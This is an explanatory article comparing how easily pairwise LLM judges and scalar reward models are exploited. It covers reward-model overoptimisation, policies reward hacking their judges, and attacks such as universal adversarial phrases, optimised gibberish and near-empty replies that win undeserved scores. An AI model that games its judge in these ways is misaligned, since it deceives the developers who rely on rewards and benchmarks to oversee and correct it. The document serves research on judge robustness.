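# Are pairwise judges harder or easier to exploit than scalar reward models?

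## What is the difference between scoring one answer and choosing between two?

A program can often check the answer to an arithmetic or coding problem, but no such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice. Developers of language models therefore use a learned judge, a model that assesses another model's answers, to supply the reward in training and to rank finished models on benchmarks. A model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes for more reward, and a developer can exploit them to raise a model's benchmark ranking.

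A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Which design is easier to exploit matters to anyone who trains or ranks language models, but the research on this is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use the word "pairwise" for several different things.

### From comparisons to a score

The best-known use of a learned judge is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, produces answers, the reward model rates them, and developers adjust the policy to earn higher ratings.

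The usual reward model is a scalar reward model, a network that reads a prompt and one answer and outputs one number. Developers generally build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The training data usually contain no such numbers, only judgments by a person or a stronger language model that one answer is better than another.

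The Bradley-Terry model bridges the gap. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 82% of the time.

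Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices probable. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, and the training step changes the two scores much more in the second case. Training on many thousands of comparisons produces a network that can score a single answer without comparing it to another.

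The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore doesn't measure how good an answer is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that differences in reward predict preferences, while the absolute value has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning.

The loss also never reaches zero. Widening the gap from 1.5 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, even though the two answers were already in the right order. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a judge of generated images, trained with a reward built on the same formula. The judge scored on a bounded scale, and continued training pushed the scores of preferred images towards the top and those of rejected images towards the bottom.

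A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number, so its ranking of the answers is consistent even when the scores are badly wrong. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C.

### Reading both answers together

A trained pairwise model compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of preference model while improving Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both models started from Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise model used the Bradley-Terry loss above. The pairwise model took the conversation and both answers as input and output a single number s, where σ(s) is the probability that the first answer is better. Its loss is −log σ(s) when the first answer was better and −log(1 − σ(s)) when the second was. The team put the better answer in a random position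 each time so that position alone would carry no information about quality.

A pairwise model processes both answers together, so it can compare their details directly. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared a pairwise and a pointwise model built on the same frozen image network, using pictures of vehicles in generated driving scenes. The pairwise model predicted 95% of the preferences in the test set, and the pointwise model 91%. However, the pairwise design does not guarantee consistent choices. The model can change its choice when the order of the two answers is swapped, or choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

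A judge need not be a purpose-built network. An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text or in token probabilities, and the same model can work in either mode, depending on the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, prompted four models in three ways:

- to score one answer
- to score two answers in a single prompt
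- to name the better of two answers

Prompts with two answers were run with the answers in both orders. The verdict was taken either as the judge's single most likely token or as the average of all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Averaging usually gave better results.

Neither mode was more accurate for every model. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse answer each, GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy at its best when naming the better answer and 88.0% when scoring each answer separately. The smaller models often did better with separate scores. These accuracies come from a fixed set of answers that nobody had optimised against the judge. A judge can do well on such a set and still have errors that are easy to find.

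### Three meanings of "pairwise"

"Pairwise" can describe the data that trained the judge, the input the judge reads, or the reward the policy receives, and these are separate choices.

Most scalar reward models are pairwise in the sense that they learn from comparisons, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* uses the phrase "Bradley-Terry pairwise formulation" for models that score a single answer. The others learn from ratings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes scalar models that fit annotators' numerical marks by minimising the squared error. Bai and colleagues refined their image judge on about 4,000 preference pairs, but the judge never sees two competing candidates together.

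Pointwise and pairwise judges differ in their input, and the term "pairwise judge" should mean only a judge that reads two answers together.

The type of judge doesn't determine the type of reward. A win-rate reward is the share of comparisons that an answer wins. Pairwise judges lead naturally to win rates, but a pointwise judge can produce them too if the higher of two scores counts as a win. Nie and colleagues did this to evaluate their chat models. They trained the policy on the pointwise model's raw scores, then used win rates from both models to choose between versions, to guard against errors peculiar to one model.

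Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned some language models to score single answers and others to choose between two, then trained policies against these judges. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, prompted one language model to do both tasks and used it to train a policy that writes long research answers.

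| Judge's training data | Judge's input | Use of the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | One answer | Raw score as reward | Nie and colleagues, pointwise model |
| Comparisons | One answer | Win rate, in evaluation only | Nie and colleagues, pointwise model |
| Ratings from 0 to 9 | One answer | Average score as reward | Liu and colleagues, pointwise judges |
| Comparisons | Two answers | Win rate as reward | Liu and colleagues, pairwise judges |
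| None specific to judging (prompt only) | One answer | Score as reward | Yang and colleagues, pointwise baselines |
| None specific to judging (prompt only) | Two answers | Win rate as reward | Yang and colleagues, pairwise baseline |

Many experiments change two of these columns at once. If a policy trained on win rates from a pairwise judge behaves better than one trained on raw scores from a pointwise judge, that result alone doesn't show whether the cause was the second answer in the prompt or the conversion to win rates.

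### How verdicts train a policy

Many of the experiments that compare judges use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, often eight. The judge's verdicts give each answer a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

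GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of the answers sampled for the same prompt from its score. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The subtraction suits Bradley-Terry scores because it removes the arbitrary constant that their training loss leaves undetermined. It also turns even a raw score into a relative reward.

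Replacing raw scores with win rates within a group discards the sizes of the gaps between answers and keeps only their order. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains image generators this way, defines an answer's reward as the number of other answers in its group that it beats, divided by G − 1, where G is the group size. In an invented example, a group has four answers, and a pairwise judge ranks them exactly as the scores do.

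| Answer | Raw score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +1.63 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.18 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.36 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.09 | 0 | −1.34 |

Both judges rank the answers in the same order, but training affects answer B differently. Under raw scores, A's large lead pulls the mean above B's score, so training makes B less likely. Under win rates, B beats two of the three other answers, so training makes it more likely.

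A third option is to compare every answer with one fixed reference answer. If the reference falls between B and C, then A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1. If all four answers beat the reference, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, unless the judge outputs probabilities instead of just picking a winner.

When answers are scored by their win rate within a group and each pair gets one verdict, every win is another answer's loss, so the average reward is always one half. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, whenever an answer's reward depends on its groupmates, the mean-centred form of GRPO credits the answer with its own expected reward minus 1/(G − 1) times its groupmates' total expected reward, where G is the group size. For win rates, the two parts reinforce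 each other because what an answer gains, its groupmates lose. Training therefore pushes towards winning as usual, but more strongly by a factor of G/(G − 1), or 8/7 in a group of eight. The policy can still shift towards answers that beat the ones it currently writes, even though the average reward cannot rise.

When a judge chooses between two answers, the training reward no longer shows progress. Yang and colleagues don't treat their tournament rewards as a sign of convergence and rely on a separate benchmark instead. Liu and colleagues track their pairwise runs by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

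Pairwise judging can also require more calls to the judge. For a group of G answers, a pointwise judge needs G calls, as does a pairwise judge with a fixed reference, but comparing every answer with every other takes G(G − 1)/2. That is 28 calls instead of 8 for a group of eight, and 276 instead of 24 for the groups of 24 that Bai and colleagues use to train several of their image generators. Running each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for a position, doubles the number of calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses both orders, so each of n answers appears in 2(n − 1) comparisons. It also tries a scheme that needs fewer comparisons, using one of the sampled answers as a pivot. Bai and colleagues point out that reducing the number of comparisons in such ways makes an answer's reward depend on which answers it is compared with.

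Measured training times grow faster than the number of calls. With eight answers per prompt, Yang and colleagues found that pointwise methods took 11.48 hours on average, while comparing every pair took 88.59 hours, nearly eight times as long for 3.5 times as many calls. A knockout tournament took 59.65 hours with only 7 calls per prompt. Longer inputs probably explain some of the extra time, and the later rounds of a tournament have to wait for the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware and gave this as their reason for not running larger pairwise experiments, so there is less evidence on pairwise training.

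### What it means to exploit a judge

A judge stands in for something else, such as what users would want on reflection. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A policy is reward hacking when it gains reward from the training judge without the quality the judge is supposed to measure.

To detect exploitation, researchers need a gold judge, which is a stronger judge or a known correct answer that measures real quality and is never used to reward the policy. Liu and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. It labels the data for training the smaller judges and later assesses the policies on about 1,000 held-out prompts. A stronger model can still have blind spots, so its scores are not a perfect measure of quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which further training raises the training judge's score but lowers the gold judge's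 score.

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a policy from its starting model by the KL divergence between the two. This is the average, over answers that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 5 nats, the policy typically gives its own answers about e^5, or 150, times the probability that the starting model gave them. Developers can also subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model.

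A judge can be exploited in two ways. In the first, a person writes text to fool it, perhaps to raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. The judge stays fixed, and the attacker may know a lot about it or nothing. A single undeserved verdict may be enough. Against a pairwise judge, the attacker usually controls only one of the two answers.

In the other threat, nobody intends to deceive the judge. The policy writes answers, the judge rewards some of them by mistake, and training makes answers of that kind more common. Liu and colleagues ran this process for up to 1,200 steps. Random errors matter less here because they tend to cancel out over many samples, while a small but consistent error can raise the reward on every prompt. The process requires no information about the judge beyond the rewards. The two threats can also overlap, when training happens to produce the kind of text that a human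 attacker would write on purpose.

A second answer gives the judge a point of comparison, but its text and the order in which the two answers appear can also sway the verdict. Whether this makes the judge harder or easier to exploit is an empirical question, and the result may differ between a person who submits one text and a policy trained against the judge for a thousand steps.

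## How quickly does optimisation wear out a scalar reward model?

Researchers have measured overoptimisation more thoroughly in scalar reward models than in pairwise judges, so scalar models are the baseline for comparison. The best-known measurements come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tracks the quality of a policy's answers as optimisation against a reward model increases.

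### A gold judge in place of people

Tracking quality in this way would take a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The team kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller scalar reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as training judges.

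The team optimised against each small model using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the policy's ordinary answers depends only on n:

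KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The team set the starting policy's average score to zero and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. As d grew, the training judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects the early gains and β how strongly they fade as the policy moves away from its starting point. The team found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. The one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But the best-of-n formula, which the team chose using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

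### A worked example

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are invented, but they show how the best-of-n curve behaves.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 10 answers achieves 83% of the maximum gain in gold score. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers. At 60,000 answers, the gain is a third smaller than at the peak, and at d = 4 the selected answers are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. The d = 4 row is well beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested. A developer who sees only the training judge's score would see an improvement in every row.

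The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or 4 times the KL. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually after its peak and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

Reinforcement learning also needs more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. For the same reason, a scalar model and a pairwise judge can be compared at equal KL only if the policies were optimised by the same method.

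### What size and data change

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. With the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so larger reward models did better only because the decline was slower.

More data also helped, though α and β followed a less regular pattern. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

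Using a larger policy and adding a KL penalty to the reward both made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. At any given KL, the penalty raised the training judge's score without measurably raising the gold score, although the team suspected that this result depended on the training settings.

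Gao and colleagues link α and β to two kinds of error. Suppose first that the reward model's score is the gold score plus random noise, fixed for each answer. Picking answers with high scores then means picking partly for lucky noise. If both quantities are normally distributed, the real share of each point gained is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold score and the noise have equal variances, half of every gain in the reward model's score is a gain in the gold score. This kind of noise makes gains smaller but cannot turn them into losses, so the fall in the gold score must have another cause.

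The decline probably happens because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length stops improving them. Gao and colleagues think that β mostly reflects failures of this kind. If so, a pairwise judge would delay the decline only if seeing a second answer helped it assess unfamiliar text, and not just judge ordinary answers with less noise.

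Retraining the reward model on new comparisons should help it score unfamiliar answers. If developers collect comparisons and retrain at k equal intervals on the way to distance d, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each interval add up to d. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

Their experiment also can't detect any difference between the gold judge's scores and what people want, because the gold judge is itself a scalar reward model. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could.

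### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons in the training data, and let K be the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point. The best achievable gain in the gold score then grows roughly in proportion to

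√min(log M, K)

With a small budget, more optimisation helps and more data does not. Once K exceeds log M, the data become the limit.

The argument uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction p of all answers is relevant, and the starting policy chooses among these independently of their scores.

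The KL budget is the first limit on how far a policy can raise its average score. Raising the average means moving probability towards high-scoring answers, which increases the KL divergence from the starting policy. If scores under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so at best the policy picks the highest-scoring of the roughly 2pM relevant answers covered. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, and the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

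Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, it then draws as many of the relevant answers as the KL budget allows and chooses the highest-ranked one. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so when both M and K are large, this method falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same growth rate holds when some of the labels are wrong.

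Extra data helps little because the number of comparisons, M, enters only through a logarithm. Increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises √log M by only 22%. Doubling the dataset raises the KL at which the amount of data becomes the limit by about log 2, or 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the 2022 design with newer models. The gold judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the training judges were scalar reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team trained the training judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

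With error-free labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for the square root is therefore weaker than the evidence for the logarithm, although statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models. When the team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, √log M explained around 95% or 96%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

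These experiments test how the peak depends on the amount of data. They involved no human labels or policy training. The team used only two optimisation methods, best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning.

In this simplified model, the upper limit also applies to a pairwise judge trained on the same M comparisons. The proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly, without a scalar score, so the limit covers every way of learning from them. A real judge can exceed this limit because it starts from a pretrained language model and can apply what it learns about one answer to similar ones. A pairwise judge might do this better than a scalar one, but the theory doesn't cover that.

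### Training on pairs without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score comes from the policy's own probabilities:

r(answer) = λ log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the answer, and λ controls how closely training keeps the policy to the starting model. Training raises a preferred answer's score over a rejected one's by making the preferred answer relatively more likely.

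Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of λ to vary the KL divergence. GPT-4, the gold judge, compared the policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

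The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, much as in the earlier experiments with reward models. The reinforcement learning formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so we can't tell from the data which of the two is right. When λ was small and the policy could move freely, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO.

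This result is puzzling at first, because there is no reward model to misjudge the policy's new answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers, where the starting model gives the first two equal probability. The data contain two conflicting comparisons, one favouring the first answer and one favouring the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives those two answers equal probability, so it is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 5% and puts the remaining 90% on the third answer, which nobody has assessed. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability onto answers outside the data.

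*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) provides similar evidence. It compares several losses for training a small summarisation model on pairs. With every loss, the model reached its best win rate at the same KL, although each loss needed a different penalty strength. The gold judge was an 11-billion-parameter model that reads two summaries side by side. The comparison includes policies trained on this judge's verdicts only as a benchmark, so it doesn't show how well such a judge withstands optimisation.

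Standard scalar reward models also learn from comparisons, and they show the same decline under optimisation, so comparative training data alone does not protect against overoptimisation. If pairwise judges are harder to exploit, the reason must be the input they receive or the way their verdicts are converted into rewards.

### Deliberate attacks on scalar models

Deliberate attacks reveal much larger errors than the curves above, which describe policies that nobody deliberately trained to exploit the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write poor answers that a target reward model would score highly. The attacker had access to the scores of the target and of a second reward model. Human annotators checked a sample of 50 cases for each method.

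| Target reward model | Success of deliberate attack | Success of ordinary overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

The right-hand column comes from policies trained on the reward for three times as long as was best for quality. Their answers often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting. So a reward model can seem fairly robust in ordinary training and still have serious errors that a determined attacker could find.

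Bukharin and colleagues also had an LLM judge, Llama 3 405B, compare the answers in each pair in both orders. The judge consistently identified the attack answer as worse in 99% of cases for the first target and 82% for the third, but in only 24% for the second, where people had identified it as worse in 83%. Side-by-side comparison did not reliably expose the attack, even though the attacker had never trained against this judge.

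When the team added about 1,000 attack answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples, policies could train for two to three times as many steps before they lost their improvement over the starting model. The retrained reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed almost all of the benefit.

Reward models can give gibberish high scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The attacker saw only the reward model's scores. In two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the resulting gibberish texts outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random text scored far below GPT-5's answers every time, so the reward model does give most nonsense low scores, and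 the attack succeeded by searching for the exceptions.

Scalar models also make mistakes on readable text without any such search. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one flawed answer that looks equally good. For the legal and policy questions, the two answers had almost the same length and structure. Eight scalar reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the flawed answer was missing necessary caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time.

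Larger models did not always score higher. The largest of the eight, with 20 billion parameters, scored 80%, behind one with 8 billion and another with 3 billion. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger reward models decline more slowly, because Gao and colleagues compared models of one family trained on the same data. Differences in training data can outweigh size when models come from different families.

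### The missing curve for pairwise judges

The formulas for scalar reward models don't necessarily apply to other judges. Even the initial rise can be absent. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that policies trained on maths problems against LLM judges that assessed one answer at a time won more approval with no detectable gain in accuracy.

A literature search found no published formula relating gold score to KL for a judge that reads two answers. The closest work is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), who trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to read two short stories and name the better one. Some of these judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. During policy training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy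 using the judge's verdicts. The gold judge was a larger pairwise model trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories.

One run used a 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, to train a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under the training judge and fell from 803 to 502 under the gold judge. Each judge's ratings are on a separate scale. The changes imply that the training judge would pick the later policy's stories over the earlier policy's about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would pick the earlier policy's about 85% of the time. A policy can therefore also overoptimize against a judge that reads both answers.

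Policies declined more under judges that reasoned before answering. Across eight pairs of matched runs, they lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 points under judges that answered immediately. Larger judges generally produced better policies, as with scalar models. In a trend fitted to the 16 runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 116 points for policies under reasoning judges and 136 points for policies under the others.

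Raychev and colleagues fitted some exploratory curves in KL but don't offer them as evidence, because they could not fully reconstruct how the KL records had been processed. The gold judge may also favour some of the training judges, since it belongs to the same model family and also gives immediate verdicts. The team trained no policy against a scalar reward model on the same stories, so their runs can't show whether such a policy's gold score would have fallen sooner.

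## Which kind of judge is more easily fooled by text written to trick it?

Several teams have tried the same attacks on both kinds of judge. The result most often cited in favour of pairwise judges comes from *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024). They added a short phrase to answers and measured how much this changed a language model's verdicts when it scored answers one at a time and when it compared them.

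### One phrase for every answer

The attacker in this study adds a phrase of up to four words to the end of an answer. The phrase is universal, meaning the same words should help any answer to any prompt. The attacker doesn't need access to the real judge. They search for the phrase on a surrogate, a smaller model they can run themselves, and hope it also works on other models. The surrogate was FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters.

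The team used SummEval, which has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat, which has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. They used a fifth of each dataset to find the phrases and the rest to test them. In pointwise mode, the judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 5. In pairwise mode, the judge compared each answer with every other answer to the same prompt, in both orders, and the answer's score was its average probability of winning.

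A rise in score and a rise in winning probability are on different scales, so the team also measured rank. They attacked one answer at a time, left its rivals unchanged and recorded where the attacked answer came. Without an attack, the average rank is 8.5 among 16 summaries and 3.5 among six replies. An attack that always works gives a rank of 1. These are the results for four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl:

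| Quality judged | Pointwise score | Pointwise rank after attack | Pairwise chance of winning | Pairwise rank after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 1.03 | 50% → 51.3% | 7.96 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 1.71 | 50% → 57.1% | 6.32 |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 1.07 | 50% → 53.9% | 3.16 |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 1.86 | 50% → 54.1% | 3.12 |

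In pointwise mode, almost any summary with the right phrase came first for overall quality. Before the attack, the average scores of the 16 summarisation systems ranged only from 3.61 to 3.79, so a gain of one point was enough to pass nearly every rival. In pairwise mode, the most successful phrase moved a summary up by about two places.

The pointwise figures for continuity are less certain than the others. The paper prints the same numbers for GPT-3.5, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

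### Why would a rival answer help?

Raina and colleagues suggest that a pointwise judge is vulnerable because the attacker only has to find an unfamiliar kind of text that the judge happens to score highly. A pairwise judge compares the attacked answer with one the attacker doesn't control, so the attacker's phrase must work against every rival answer.

This argument is incomplete. If a phrase lifts every answer's pointwise score to about 4.7, an answer containing it also beats every rival. If a pairwise judge scored each answer separately and then compared the scores, the phrase would work equally well in pointwise and pairwise judging. The explanation holds only if the rival answer changes how the judge evaluates the attacked one.

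The paper's appendix allows a rough test of whether the variety of rivals was the main obstacle. The search used answers from only two of the systems in each dataset, so if variety were the main obstacle, the phrases should have worked much better on those two systems than on the others. For consistency, the phrase added 6.6 percentage points to the chance of winning when both answers came from those two systems, and 6.9 points when neither did. For overall summary quality, the phrase also worked no better when both answers came from those systems. In the conversations it did work better on them, but by less than two points. The test is only rough because even those two systems were answering new prompts.

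Raina and colleagues also tested whether the pairwise judge is harder to trick because it sees each pair in both orders, so the same phrase has to push it towards the first answer in one case and the second in the other. They removed this difficulty by fixing the attacked summary in one position and searching for a phrase again. With the longest phrases they report, the average rank improved from 7.96 under the ordinary attack to 6.81 in the first position and 7.06 in the second. The judge became slightly easier to trick, but was still much harder to trick than in pointwise mode. The team concluded that something else accounts for much of the robustness, but did not identify it.

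Accuracy may explain part of the gap in vulnerability, but not all of it. For summaries, FlanT5-xl's correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.55 in pairwise mode and 0.25 in pointwise mode, and a judge that follows quality more closely should be harder to fool. But for replies, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.36, and the pointwise judge was still far more vulnerable.

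### How far does the result carry?

The search for phrases was simple and worked poorly in pairwise mode. The two-word phrase for overall summary quality reduced the chance of winning to 46.5%. A second search method barely changed the pairwise ranks, but it also weakened the pointwise attacks, so it was not a more demanding test. A better search might have narrowed the gap between the modes.

The judges were also small and are now old. The pointwise phrases transferred to larger models with mixed success. When the judges scored continuity, attacked replies reached an average rank of 1.17 with Llama 2 7B, 1.22 with Mistral 7B and 1.86 with GPT-3.5. When they scored overall summary quality, the average rank was 2.30 with Llama 2, but 10.46 with Mistral and 9.48 with GPT-3.5, both worse than with no attack.

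The pairwise phrases had a mild effect at best on the larger models. This is weak evidence, because the phrases had hardly worked even on the surrogate. The team never searched for a phrase directly on a larger pairwise judge, and they left GPT-3.5 out of the pairwise tests because of cost.

UniEval, a pointwise judge that other researchers had trained specifically to score summaries, also resisted this kind of attack. For overall quality, the four-word phrase lowered attacked summaries to an average rank of 11.9. The most successful attack on UniEval, for fluency, reached a rank of 7.25. Specialised training thus protected UniEval about as well as comparison protected FlanT5-xl.

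### Answers with nothing in them

Some pointwise judges accept replies that make no attempt to solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that read a question, its correct answer and one attempted solution, then mark the solution right or wrong. The team submitted ten such replies, each a few words long at most, to every question in five benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

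| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for any reply and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained by the team) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges were fooled even though they had a correct answer to compare against, so a second text is not enough to protect a judge. How the judge uses that text seems to matter more. Removing the question left Qwen2.5-72B with only the reply and the correct answer to match. This cut the share of empty replies it accepted from 88% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions.

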